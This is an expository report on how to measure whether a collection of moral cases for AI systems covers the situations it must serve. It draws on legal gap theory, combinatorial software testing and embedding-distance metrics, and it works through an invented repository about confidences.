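# Measuring how well a collection of moral cases covers the situations it must serve

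## What a moral case repository is and what covering a space of situations means

A moral case repository is a collection of cases that a person or an AI system can consult when a new situation comes up. Each case describes a situation and gives a verdict on what should be done. A case used to decide a new situation is a precedent. A repository's usefulness depends a good deal on what is missing from it. If it has no case about a secret shared by a child, for example, a user facing that situation has to apply a case that fits less well or rely on something other than cases. Coverage is the extent to which a repository represents, or can be used to decide, the situations it exists to serve. A gap is a situation, or a kind of situation, that it does not cover. Neither term has a more precise settled definition, and much of the disagreement about how to measure coverage comes from this.

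Between the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries, theologians and lawyers practised casuistry. They examined the circumstances of a particular case instead of strictly applying an ethical theory to it, often by comparing the case with a paradigm case whose verdict few people disputed. Critics later rejected the method as too easy to manipulate. Common law courts also reason from cases, but with more discipline. A decision in one dispute guides later rulings on similar disputes, and general principles emerge from the accumulated decisions. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) describes a judge who looks for the pattern in earlier decisions and extends it to the dispute at hand. The precedents limit how far the judge can depart from other judges' decisions, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

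One reason to give AI systems a collection of cases is that written principles leave room for interpretation. A developer can instruct a model to be fair, but the model interprets the word based on how it was used in the training data, and the developer cannot easily predict the result. Caputo argues that decided examples give such words more specific content. There is also a political reason, since people who cannot agree on a principle may still agree on what to do in a particular case. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes a repository of precedents that test the principles in an AI system's written constitution, with developers adding novel cases as these reveal gaps. It places most of this work in the development phase. Under this plan, developers discover a gap when a troublesome case arrives. Measuring coverage would let them look for gaps earlier.

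### The University of Washington process

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out a procedure for building a repository and tried it on legal advice. Each case begins as a question someone might ask a chatbot, and the verdict is about what sort of reply would be appropriate. For a dispute between a landlord and a guest, the repository would therefore record how an AI system should respond when one of them asks for help, not who is in the right.

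The group began with 33 seed cases. Many came from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice, and others came from existing case studies and case law. In one case, the owner of a mobile game company asks what the company's legal strategy should include. Its games are free, it has millions of users across the United States, and it earns money from in-game purchases, advertisements and the sale of user data.

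In August 2023 the researchers held six online workshops, each with three or four participants, for a total of 20 legal experts, including lawyers from the US and the UK and two law students. The experts looked at seed cases alongside five types of reply: a content-policy warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. They chose the types they would have no concerns about a member of the public receiving, then explained which aspects of the case led to their choice. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operates, whether minors play, what kind of data it collects, what its terms of service say, and whether the advertisers also collect data. Features are properties of a situation, like these, that may affect the verdict. The project's poster, which Feng, Chen and colleagues also titled *Case Repositories*,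 reports 28 features from the six workshops.

The researchers then used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to write variations. The prompt contained a starting case, one feature to vary, and the number of versions to write, n. A larger n divided the feature more finely. With n = 3 and the advertisers' data practices as the feature, GPT-4 wrote one version in which the advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect data but don't share it, and one in which they share it with the company.

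Changing one feature at a time takes little work, but it misses most combinations of features. If each of the game case's five features had only two values, there would be 32 possible versions, and changing one feature of the seed at a time would cover six of them, including the seed. A version with both child players and advertisers who share data would need a second round of changes, starting from a case that GPT-4 had already altered.

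Members of the public supply the judgments in the last step. A crowd worker rates each of the five reply types from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm other people who ask the same question. Workers can also edit a generated case, for instance to remove a nonsensical detail, and the edited case goes back for judgment. The loop continues until there are enough judgments and refinements, and Feng and colleagues write that they are "currently exploring metrics that can help us determine when we reach this sufficiency".

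That admission concerns when to stop collecting, which is a narrower matter than coverage. A repository could have hundreds of careful ratings on each of its cases and still contain nothing about wills or immigration. Feng and colleagues say that the GPT-4 variations improve coverage of the "case space", among other things, but they do not define coverage. They also expect some new queries to have no closely related precedent, and they propose adding those queries to the repository as they come in. Caputo, who has since begun collaborating with the group, noted in an essay written mostly in 2024 that nobody had yet used the approach to train a model. There was therefore no early evidence from training on how much an incomplete repository matters.

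### Whether a measure has followed

The group does not appear to have published such a metric since. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, only hypothesize that the density of past cases affects how many of them a decision-maker needs to see. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, observed nine mental-health experts over 15 weeks as they sorted example queries into a taxonomy (a list of kinds of situation) and drafted rules for a chatbot. The researchers then built a tool for that sort of work. In their proposed procedure, participants draft rules, test them on scenarios and add new scenarios until the session ends, so the timetable determines when there are enough scenarios.

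*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) offers something closer to a stopping rule. It estimates how ambiguous a policy is from how much raters disagree about whether the policy permits or prohibits each of a set of cases. To find out how many cases they need, the team scores a group of policies with the full set of cases and raters, scores them again with smaller random subsets, and checks whether the policies still rank in the same order. In one trial, the full set consisted of 20 real campus-speech controversies and 30 raters simulated by a language model. Rankings based on ten cases and ten raters had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the full-set ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order.

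This is a sensible check, but it measures stability only within the pool of cases that the researchers already have. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish convergence to the broader range of cases that further generation could produce. That limitation is serious for a moral repository. If every case in the pool concerned adults, a random half would give much the same results as the whole, and the check would indicate that there were enough cases even though none concerned children. Language models make this worse because, as Dong and colleagues also point out, the cases they generate on repeated prompting tend to resemble earlier ones. The scores may therefore stabilize only because the model has stopped producing anything different.

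### An invented repository

A small, invented repository makes it easier to compare definitions of coverage. It holds 40 cases on a single question, whether an AI assistant should disclose something that a person (the confider) has told it in confidence. Its verdicts have no authority. Three features describe each case.

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Who is at risk if the assistant stays silent | nobody, the confider, a third party |
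| Who asks for the information | family, employer, stranger |
| Whether the assistant promised secrecy | yes, no |

Each combination of values is a cell, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells. In one case, a woman tells the assistant that she has stopped taking her heart medication, the assistant promises to keep this to itself, and her brother then asks it whether she is well. This case belongs in the cell where the person who confided is at risk, a family member is asking, and the assistant made a promise. The verdict might be that the assistant should tell him. Forty cases are enough to put two in every cell with four left over, but they could also all fall in five or six cells, so the total doesn't show how many cells are covered.

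### Four choices behind "covers the space"

Anyone who claims that these 40 cases cover the space of confidences has already made four choices, usually without mentioning them.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as a single situation. If the woman's sister asks in place of her brother, most people would call it the same situation. This is less obvious if her estranged husband asks, although the table puts him under "family" too. The same difficulty affects the number of variations in the Washington process. If all 28 features applied to all 33 seeds, then n = 3 would yield 2,772 variations, and n = 6 would yield twice as many without revealing a new kind of problem. The features are not fixed either. The poster has 28 from six workshops, while *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) attributes 25 from seven workshops to a later paper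 on legal advice by Inyoung Cheong, a member of the Washington group, and co-authors. In the mental-health workshops, the experts had to decide when to merge two labels and when to split them, and they spent much of their time on the wording of labels. A count of situations therefore depends on how finely someone divides them, and so does any percentage that uses such a count as its denominator.

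Measuring coverage also requires deciding which situations belong to the space. It might contain everything that could happen, only what users bring to the system, or mainly the disputes. Feng and colleagues, in *PolicyPad*, prefer scenarios that represent real use and suggest chatbot logs as a source. Dong and colleagues want hard cases, and prompt a language model to write ones that comply with one policy while violating another. A set of cases that meets one of these standards may fall short of the other. The 2023 process mixes the two, since it starts from real questions and then generates variations that nobody has seen in practice. It also filters cases. Feng and colleagues suspect that cases which lack key details, or on which people take no firm stance, make weak precedents. That seems reasonable for precedents, but real users presumably leave out key details often, and a repository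 without such cases will be of little help when they do. This is a gap in coverage only if the space includes incomplete accounts.

A definition of coverage also needs a rule for when two situations are alike. The rule can compare their features or their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Chen and Zhang retrieve past cases by distance between embeddings. The two methods can give different results. In the table, the heart medication case is identical to one in which a mother asks about a son who has confided a plan to drive across a desert alone, if the assistant promised secrecy in both, but the embeddings of the two texts may well be far apart.

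Likeness need not even run in both directions. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) uses the term "case coverage" for a relation between one new case and one old one, in an experiment on invented credit card applications. An old case is relevant if the factors present in the new case cover the old situation. An application with all ten possible factors should therefore cover any earlier application, while an earlier one with only six factors would not cover it in return. No ordinary distance can express this, because the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A. (The usage also turns the more common one around: here the new case does the covering.)

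The remaining choice is what a stored case must do for a new one, which is probably where people misunderstand each other most. Caputo borrows an old legal definition under which later judges may take a precedent "as an example or rule for subsequent cases". An example informs a judgment, whereas a rule settles it and, in common law, can bind a judge who disagrees with it. Suppose a man tells the assistant, under the same promise, that he has stopped taking his insulin, and his employer asks how he is. The heart medication case is plainly relevant, but it does not obviously settle what the assistant should say, because a brother may be entitled to know things that an employer is not. The repository covers the new situation if a relevant case is enough, but it may not if coverage requires a decision. More cases would not necessarily help, since several extrapolations can fit the same precedents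 equally well. On Caputo's account, a judge in that position has to turn to considerations outside the precedents, such as justice or policy.

### Five views of coverage

Different combinations of these choices lead to different measures of coverage, which can give different results for the same 40 cases. The simplest measure is the share of cells that contain at least one decided case. A measure better suited to free text counts a situation as covered when its embedding is close enough to that of a stored case. A statistical measure is the probability that the next situation to arrive belongs to a kind already in the repository, and the remaining probability is called the missing mass. In case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting stored solutions, the measure is competence, the share of target problems that the system can solve from its cases. A fifth view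 is that there is no such quantity to measure, because moral situations do not form a space with fixed dimensions or distances.

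## Coverage as the share of feature combinations that have a decided case

The simplest of these measures is the share of feature combinations that have a decided case. Calculating it requires only a list of features, the values each can take, and some counting. Anyone can check the result by hand, without a language model or a sample of users. The count also shows which combinations have no decided case, and each of these describes a case that somebody could write. Much of the theory comes from legal philosophers, who wanted to know what it means for the law to have no answer.

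### Gaps in a legal system

Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, two Argentine legal philosophers, worked out the logic in *Normative Systems* (1971). They begin with the properties that a lawmaker treats as relevant to some action. If each of n properties can be present or absent, and none implies or excludes another, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Three properties give eight combinations and ten give 1,024. Alchourrón and Bulygin call each combination an elementary case, so their "case" is what this report calls a cell, not an entry in a repository. A normative system links these cases to solutions, and a case without a solution is a normative gap.

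Rodríguez (1999), in *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa*, discusses an example from Argentine property law. Someone in possession of another person's land transfers it to a third party, and the owner wants it back. Under the Civil Code, the answer depended on whether the person transferring the land acted in good faith, whether the recipient did, and whether the recipient paid. The Code had solutions for various combinations of these conditions, but none for the case where both acted in good faith and the recipient paid. If it had solutions for the other seven combinations, coverage was 7 of 8, or 87.5%. This figure gives every combination the same weight, although the missing one is arguably the hardest, since both the owner and the buyer are innocent and one of them has to lose.

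Under the strict definition, a cell can have a verdict and still be a gap. Rodríguez explains that a full solution makes an action obligatory, forbidden or optional (a person may do it or refrain), and that a case without one is a gap. If the verdict on the heart medication case were only that the assistant may tell the woman's brother, it would leave open whether the assistant may also keep quiet, so Alchourrón and Bulygin would not count that cell as solved. The share of cells that hold a case can therefore be higher than the share that have a full solution.

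The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen denied that the law has gaps, because it permits whatever it does not forbid. Alchourrón and Bulygin replied that "permits" is ambiguous. If it means only that no norm forbids the action, the principle is true of every legal system but does not fill the gap. If it means that some norm allows the action, the principle holds only where lawmakers have enacted such a norm. The makers of a repository could similarly give every cell an answer by adding a rule that the assistant stays silent whenever no case requires it to speak, even though nobody had thought about the situations in the empty cells. Such a default may be sensible, but its effect on coverage is a reason to report it separately from the count of decided cases.

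Contradictions can also raise the coverage score. Ratti and Rodríguez, in *On Coherence as a Formal Property of Normative Systems*, describe completeness as having a legal consequence for every set of relevant facts. They prove that a system which both forbids and permits an action is complete with regard to that action, because completeness requires only one of the two norms. In a repository, two cases in the same cell with opposite verdicts would likewise count as coverage, although they would not help a user who consulted them. A coverage report should therefore include the number of cells with conflicting verdicts.

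Alchourrón and Bulygin treat completeness as an ideal and do not think that real legal systems achieve it. According to Vergara's *Ciencia jurídica y sistemas normativos* (2015), they explain that lawyers expect it anyway because judges must decide every dispute within their court's jurisdiction and give reasons drawn from existing law, which seems to imply that existing law always contains an answer. Alchourrón and Bulygin also saw more value in systematising small areas of law than in an all-embracing system, because a small area can be treated more exhaustively. This supports using a grid for a repository about one question, such as confidences, more than for one that has to serve every user of a general chatbot.

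### The 40 cases on a grid

Suppose that the invented repository's 40 cases about confidences fall into the 18 cells as follows.

| Who asks, and whether the assistant promised secrecy | Nobody at risk | Confider at risk | Third party at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, promise | filled | filled | filled |
| Family, no promise | filled | filled | filled |
| Employer, promise | empty | filled | empty |
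| Employer, no promise | filled | filled | empty |
| Stranger, promise | empty | empty | empty |
| Stranger, no promise | filled | filled | filled |

Twelve of the 18 cells contain a case, so coverage is 67%. The empty cells show which cases to add next. The repository has no case in which an employer asks and a third party is at risk, such as one where a bus driver confides that he drinks before his shifts and the bus company asks the assistant about him. It also has no case in which a stranger asks after the assistant has promised secrecy.

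Since 40 cases share 12 cells, at least one cell holds four or more, and an editor could remove 28 of the cases without changing the figure. Alchourrón and Bulygin would call a system redundant where it solves the same case several times in the same way. Some of that repetition may be useful in a moral repository, because a brother and an estranged husband share a cell. But an editor who wants a higher score has no reason to write a second case for a cell that already has one, however varied the situations in that cell are.

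### Counting pairs instead of full combinations

Full grids soon become too large to fill. If the 28 features from the University of Washington workshops were all yes-or-no questions, the grid would have 2²⁸ (268,435,456) cells. Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings. One of their solutions is combinatorial testing, also known as t-way testing. The tester picks a small number t, lists every combination of values for every group of t features, and counts how many of these combinations appear in at least one test. With t = 1, the tester checks whether each value appears in a test, and with t = 2, whether each pair of values from two different features does. When t equals the number of features, the list is the full grid.

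For n yes-or-no features, the number of t-feature combinations to cover is the number of ways to choose t features from n, multiplied by 2ᵗ. The 28 features therefore produce 1,512 pairs of feature values. A single case fills only one of the 268 million cells, but it contains 378 pairs, one for each way of choosing two features, so a complete score is achievable. Software testers use this measure because they expect most faults to need only a few settings to coincide, so a test set that contains every small combination should trigger most of them.

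The confidences repository does well by these standards. It covers all 8 single values (three for who is at risk, three for who asks, two for the promise) and 19 of 21 pairs. It has no case in which an employer asks and a third party is at risk, and none in which a stranger asks and the assistant has promised secrecy. Those two missing pairs account for five of the six empty cells. In the sixth, an employer asks, nobody is at risk and the assistant has promised secrecy, for instance when a worker has confided that she is applying for other jobs. Counting pairs does not reveal that this cell is empty, because each of its pairs occurs in some other case.

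Whether covering every pair of features is enough depends on how moral features combine. Suppose the repository's verdicts are that the assistant may answer an employer about harmless matters if it made no promise, that it should keep a promise when the family asks about something harmless, and that it should break a promise to an employee whose life is in danger. Together these three cases contain every pair of features in the job-hunting case, but reasonable people could still disagree about the verdict in that case. If each feature counted for or against disclosure by a fixed amount, covering pairs would be more than enough. But moral rules often have exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions, so the verdict may change only when three or four features appear together. Software testers can look at past faults to decide how large t should be, but to decide this for moral verdicts, someone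 would first have to collect enough decided cases.

Pair counts and cell counts can also rank repositories differently. In the example, nine well-chosen cases can cover all 21 pairs. A repository with only those nine would score 100% on pairs and 50% on cells, while the existing repository scores 90% on pairs and 67% on cells.

The Washington process varies one feature of a seed case at a time. With five yes-or-no features, the seed and its five variations cover 30 of the 40 possible pairs of feature values. They miss the ten in which both features have changed. Six versions could cover all 40 if the researchers chose them differently. They could keep the seed and write five more versions, changing each feature in three of the five and using a different set of three for each feature. Any two sets of three chosen from five must overlap, so any two features change together in at least one version.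 Because the sets differ, each feature also changes in at least one version where the other does not.

Versions that change several details at once are harder to learn from, because if the verdict changes too, nobody can tell which detail was responsible. Changing one detail at a time makes that clear, so a repository probably needs some versions of each kind.

### When the list of features is too short

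All of these figures assume that the features are the right ones. Alchourrón and Bulygin call a case an axiological gap if it has a solution but the solution ignores a property that ought to matter. They define this by comparing complementary cases, which differ only in whether they have a certain property. The property is relevant in the descriptive sense if the system treats the two cases differently, and in the prescriptive sense if it ought to. An axiological gap exists where the property is relevant only in the prescriptive sense.

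Rodríguez reports an example from Alchourrón and Bulygin, a German case from 1927. A doctor had performed an abortion to save a woman whose pregnancy had made her suicidal. The Criminal Code punished abortion without distinction, but the court acquitted him. It held that the Code had a gap and filled it by extending an article on necessity, which covered only danger to the person acting or to a relative. In Alchourrón and Bulygin's view, the Code had a clear solution, which the court thought unjust because the lawmaker had left out a circumstance the court considered relevant. A grid drawn from the Code would have counted this combination of features as decided.

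Coverage and quality need separate checks, because a bad verdict does not by itself prove that a feature is missing. If the experts considered a child's age and still reached a decision that most people reject, the repository has a poor case but no axiological gap.

Suppose a reviewer of the confidences repository notices that every confider in it is an adult. The editors then add a yes-or-no feature for whether the confider is a minor, which doubles the number of cells.

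| What is counted | Original three features | With the confider's age added |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 8 of 8 (100%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Pairs of values | 19 of 21 (90%) | 27 of 37 (73%) |
| Full cells | 12 of 18 (67%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Cell coverage has halved, though the repository still contains the same 40 cases. The editors might argue that employers seldom ask about children and remove the six cells in which an employer does. That would raise coverage to 12 of 30, or 40%. Coverage figures are comparable only if they are based on the same list of features and cells. An organisation that published its coverage every year would report higher figures if it never looked for new features.

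The kind of gap the reviewer has found depends on whom the 40 verdicts cover. If they are about people in general, the repository has an answer for a child who confides in the assistant, but that answer wrongly ignores age. If they are about adults, it has no answer. Guastini (2020), in *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin*, argues that normative and axiological gaps always depend on interpretation in this way, so the same gap can be normative on one reading of the norms and axiological on another. This seems right for the example. Under the first reading, an AI system would apply the adult verdicts to a ten-year-old with apparent support from precedent, whereas under the second it would find no precedent. Editors can reduce the risk by stating whom each verdict is meant for.

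Ruiz Manero (2010) makes a different criticism, as he thinks Alchourrón and Bulygin have an impoverished view of norms. He divides the law into rules and the principles that underlie them, and uses these two levels to redefine both kinds of gap. On a view like this, a count of cells leaves out relevant information, because an empty cell is less worrying if the reasons behind neighbouring cases clearly extend to it, and a filled cell is more worrying if its verdict conflicts with those reasons.

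One way to find a missing feature is to ask whether the lawmaker would have decided differently after considering it. Rodríguez mentions a law of Bologna that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets. The jurist Pufendorf took it not to apply to a surgeon who opened the veins of someone who had collapsed there, presumably because the lawmakers would have agreed. Rodríguez warns that such claims are very hard to prove and that jurists sometimes use them to disguise their own values. The makers of a repository can check more easily if the experts who gave the verdicts are still available. They can change the woman in the heart medication case to a girl of twelve and ask the same experts again. Opposite verdicts within one cell may also point to a missing feature, because the experts may have been responding to something the grid leaves out. But asking the experts again requires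 somebody to think of age first, and finding opposite verdicts requires the conflicting cases to be in the repository already.

### Coverage maps that change during testing

Engineers who test autonomous vehicles also work with lists of features that they expect to be incomplete. In 2026 Yoav Hollander, writing on The Foretellix CTO Blog, proposed that researchers use the same method, coverage-driven verification, to train AI systems and check how they behave. Developers increasingly train a self-driving car's software as a single whole, so testers have no clear boundaries between modules to check. They instead divide up the conditions in which the car drives, such as the weather, the type of road and the behaviour of other road users. For an AI system, Hollander's dimensions (his word for features) include the kind of temptation it faces, its role, what it knows and how severe the situation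 is.

Instead of testing every full combination, a tester starts with single values or pairs of values from two dimensions. Each value or pair is a bucket, within which the tester chooses the values of all other dimensions at random. The tester then records how many times each bucket has been tested compared with the number expected, and how often the system failed.

One of his illustrative buckets, in which an AI chief executive is tempted to make a profit, has 23% coverage and a failure rate of 0.5%. Another, in which an AI researcher could gain in reputation, has 95% coverage and a failure rate of 5.2%. The first bucket looks much safer, but there is less evidence for it. If the tester had expected to run 1,000 scenarios in each bucket, 0.5% would be about one failure in 230 runs. The grid of confidences could also show the number of cases in each cell, since "filled" can mean one case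 or ten.

Someone extending the confidences repository could take the missing pair of employer and third party, then choose the promise, the type of danger and how long ago the confider spoke at random. Repeated draws would bring in details that have no feature of their own, and Hollander considers this a reasonable substitute, in many cases, for adding more dimensions. The substitute is harder to rely on in a moral repository because each new case needs a verdict that somebody has thought about, whereas simulated runs mainly need computing time once the simulation and its automatic checks exist.

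The list of buckets, which he calls a coverage map, is meant to change. The developer trains a model on a few stories for each bucket, evaluates it and records the failures by bucket. Further training then targets the general area around a failure instead of the exact scenario. If two dimensions interact strongly, the tester tries every combination of their values. If the time over which a profit accrues matters, the tester splits profit into short-term and long-term. Anyone who suspects that a dimension is missing can also copy the map, add the dimension, try some scenarios and discard the copy if they find nothing. Looking for axiological gaps this way takes little effort, and it would work for a repository too. For example, ten cases about children would give the editors good evidence of whether age belongs on the grid.

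When a failure turns up, the tester alters its details to find out how far the problem extends. Hollander distinguishes implementation bugs from spec bugs. In an implementation bug, the map has a bucket for the area, but the developer trained the model too little on it. In a spec bug, the specification omits the area because nobody thought of it. An example might be an AI chief executive colluding with a competitor on prices. Spec bugs are obvious once somebody has found them, but nobody can list them in advance, and he thinks they are often the more dangerous kind. Like axiological gaps, they can stay hidden even when the map is completely filled, so he advises looking outside it. Vehicle testers read accident databases for ideas, and he suggests that AI researchers read about antitrust cases and governance scandals. For confidences, the equivalent might be complaints against doctors and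 lawyers who broke them, or kept them when they should not have.

Hollander describes a problem he calls dimension explosion, in which there is no fixed set of dimensions to sample from. He considers it "perhaps the hardest" of the problems he discusses. For example, an AI chief executive might run a restaurant or a chain of vending machines. Each business has its own strategies, and each strategy has features that the others lack. He distinguishes this from state explosion, in which the dimensions are known but have too many combinations. Sampling copes with state explosion fairly well. For dimension explosion, he suggests testing one type of business at a time, organising the map by how harm comes about, sampling types of business at random, or using a more abstract simulation, but he does not claim that any of these is sufficient.

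Moral situations seem at least as exposed to this problem. Confidences alone raise questions about age, mental illness, the law, how the assistant learned the secret and whether the person who confided it has since died. A repository about loyalty or fair pay would need a different list of questions. Keeping the field small delays the problem, which is another reason to follow Alchourrón and Bulygin's advice about scope.

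Failure rates also have limited meaning, even with a good map. Hollander considers the method stronger for safety, where failures happen by accident, than for security, where an opponent looks for the worst case. A similar distinction applies to empty cells. If most questions from strangers reached the assistant when it had made no promise, the empty cells that combine a stranger with a promise would seldom matter in ordinary use. But someone who wanted to extract a secret could learn that the assistant has no precedent for that combination and arrange to ask in those circumstances.

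### Category counts in dilemma datasets

Two datasets from 2026 describe their breadth more simply, by the number of dilemmas in each category. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can follow a stated order of moral priorities. It uses 90 dilemmas, 15 in each of six categories: trolley problems, medicine, scarce resources, animals, choices between different kinds of being (such as saving a human or a robot), and interpersonal conflicts. In t-way testing terms, counting dilemmas by category measures coverage of single values for a single feature. This coverage is always 100%, because researchers list only the categories for which they have written dilemmas.

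Singh and colleagues chose the categories to capture several finer distinctions, including direct versus indirect harm and action versus omission. Their results suggest that these distinctions matter more than the category labels. They tested ten small and medium-sized models, and all ten pulled a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one in over 90% of runs. When saving the five meant pushing someone off a footbridge, nine of the ten did nothing in more than half the runs, even under instructions that required the push. Both dilemmas belong to the trolley category, so a set of 15 lever dilemmas would have the same count as a set of 15 that mixed lever and footbridge dilemmas, although the two sets would give very different impressions of the models.

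The researchers presented each dilemma in every combination of four orders of priority, an urgent or reflective version, and priorities written out or not, which makes 16 settings. A similar table for the situations, crossing direct and indirect harm with the six categories, would show breadth better than the equal rows of 15, but it would still cover only harm. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they leave honesty, autonomy and fairness for later work, and these values are at stake in many of the confidences.

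Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) present 307 dilemmas in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* A person faces the choice in 156 of them, which are adapted from film synopses, and an AI system faces it in the other 151. They describe the result as "broad thematic coverage", while noting that some categories are larger than others. They sort the human dilemmas into eight categories of moral value, such as honesty and privacy, but the AI dilemmas into eight areas of application, such as business and healthcare. The counts therefore cannot show whether the dataset includes an AI system that faces a privacy dilemma in a hospital. Other researchers derive their categories from dilemmas that people have reported, but counting by category has this limitation wherever the categories come from.

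Uneven counts matter most where a small category behaves differently from the rest. Choi and colleagues added two options to each dilemma, a compromise and an alternative that reframes the conflict. Among the human dilemmas, compromise was a frequent choice in most categories, but both added options were rarely chosen in safety and security, one of the less common categories. An average over the whole set would largely reflect the larger categories, and there are fewer safety and security dilemmas for checking whether the exception holds.

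Neither set of categories records whether a compromise is available, though the experiment suggests that this matters too. Human participants chose one of the two added options about 60% of the time, so what people judge best depends heavily on which options they have. The availability of a compromise is therefore a strong candidate for a relevant property under Alchourrón and Bulygin's test of complementary cases. The confidences grid also lacks a feature for it. If the assistant had time to persuade the woman to tell her brother about the medication herself, the right answer might be neither to disclose nor simply to stay silent, but every case in that cell might have been decided without considering this possibility.

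## Coverage as closeness to a stored case in embedding space

The confidences grid leaves out a confider's age and the possibility of a compromise until somebody adds them. Embeddings can be used to measure coverage without a list of features. A situation counts as covered if its embedding is close enough to that of a stored case. An editor can then compare 40 cases with thousands of chatbot messages without reading them all. The method assumes that texts with similar embeddings are also morally similar.

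### From a text to a distance

An embedding model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one, which also depends on the surrounding words. It then combines these into one vector for the whole text, the embedding, often by averaging them. The usual way to compare two vectors x and y is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

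The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, so a smaller distance means a closer match.

These numbers are hard to interpret without reference points. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) provide two in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, where they used an embedding model to check whether their edits to a set of moral dilemmas had preserved the meaning. The average cosine similarity was 0.90 (a distance of 0.10) between a dilemma and its lightly edited version, and 0.27 (a distance of 0.73) between dilemmas paired at random. A different embedding model could produce quite different values, so an editor who changes models has to find new reference points.

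### Three measures

Suppose there are N situations and M stored cases, and let dᵢ be the distance from situation i to its nearest case. The simplest measure is the share of situations within some distance ε of a case:

share covered = (number of situations with dᵢ ≤ ε) / N

Suppose the editors of the confidences repository collect 100 new situations from users. Of these, 55 lie within 0.2 of a stored case, 80 within 0.3 and 97 within 0.4. Coverage is therefore 55%, 80% or 97%, depending on ε. (The 100 situations are only a sample, so each figure is also an estimate, of the kind that Monte Carlo methods produce.)

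These results can conflict with those from the grid, where the same cases covered 67% of cells. The grid has a gap where a promise of secrecy has been made before a stranger asks, but the repository has cases in which a stranger asks and no promise has been made. Texts describing the two situations may differ by a single sentence, so their embeddings are probably close, and the embedding measure could count the gap as covered.

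The covering radius is the largest distance from any situation to its nearest case:

covering radius = the largest dᵢ

If the most remote of the 100 situations is 0.55 from its nearest stored case, the covering radius is 0.55. This measure needs no threshold, but it depends entirely on one situation, so a recipe pasted into the chat by mistake could determine the result.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, avoid both a fixed threshold and this dependence on one point. They wanted to compare computer-generated images with real ones, but the calculation works equally well with stored cases in place of generated images and users' situations in place of real ones. Draw a ball around each situation that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other situations. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least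 one stored case:

coverage = (number of balls containing a case) / N

Density uses the same balls but counts every time a case falls inside one:

density = (total number of times a case falls inside a ball) / (k × M)

Density averages 1 if the cases and the situations come from the same source, and it can exceed 1 if the cases cluster where situations are common. Low density would suggest that many cases are unlike any situation users bring. Density could therefore help check the variations that GPT-4 wrote for the University of Washington group, some of which may describe situations that never occur.

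Naeem and colleagues also calculate the score to expect when the situations and cases come from the same source. If we rank the other 99 situations and the 40 cases by their distance from one situation, every order is then equally likely. That situation is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours are all situations. For k = 5, the probability of this is 99/139 × 98/138 × 97/137 × 96/136 × 95/135, or about 18%. A repository whose cases were a random sample of what users bring would therefore score about 82%, and the editors should compare their result with 82% instead of 100%. With k = 1, the expected score would be only 29%. Naeem and colleagues use k = 5 and 10,000 of each, which gives an expected score of 96.9%.

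The standard is more lenient for rare situations than for common ones. An unusual situation has distant neighbours and so a large ball, which may contain a case that fits it badly. This leniency is reasonable for judging a set of images as a whole, but less suitable for a repository in which the unusual situations include threats of violence.

### Choosing which case to add

An editor who can afford ten more verdicts can use the same distances to decide which situations to send to the experts. In *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sener and Savarese (2017) choose images for people to label by trying to make the covering radius as small as possible, a task known as the k-center problem. There are more than 17 trillion ways to pick ten situations out of 100, so they start with a greedy method, which makes one choice at a time:

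1. Find the distance from each situation to its nearest stored case.
2. Pick the situation with the largest distance and obtain a verdict on it.
3. Add it to the repository, and update the distance of every situation that is closer to the new case than to any old one.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose the three situations more than 0.4 from any stored case are a widow asking what her late husband confided (0.55), a son asking the same about his late mother (0.52), and a police officer asking about a burglary (0.45). The editor adds the widow's situation first. If the son's situation is 0.1 from hers, its distance drops to 0.1, and the editor adds the police officer's next. These two additions bring all 100 situations within 0.4 of a stored case. The method has also led the editor to situations in which the confider has died, although the grid has no feature for death. Researchers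 who stress-tested the written specifications of AI models in 2025 also used k-center selection.

The greedy method may not find the best set of additions, but the radius it reaches is at most twice the smallest radius that any set of the same size could reach. Suppose it has added ten situations and the most remote remaining one is at distance r from its nearest case. These eleven situations are all at least r from one another and from the original cases, because the method always picks the most remote situation. Let r* be the smallest radius that any ten additions could reach. If one of the eleven lies within r* of an original case, r is at most r*. Otherwise, each of the eleven lies within r* of one of the ten best additions, so at least two lie within r* of the same addition. Those two are at most 2r* apart and at least r apart, so r is at most 2r*.

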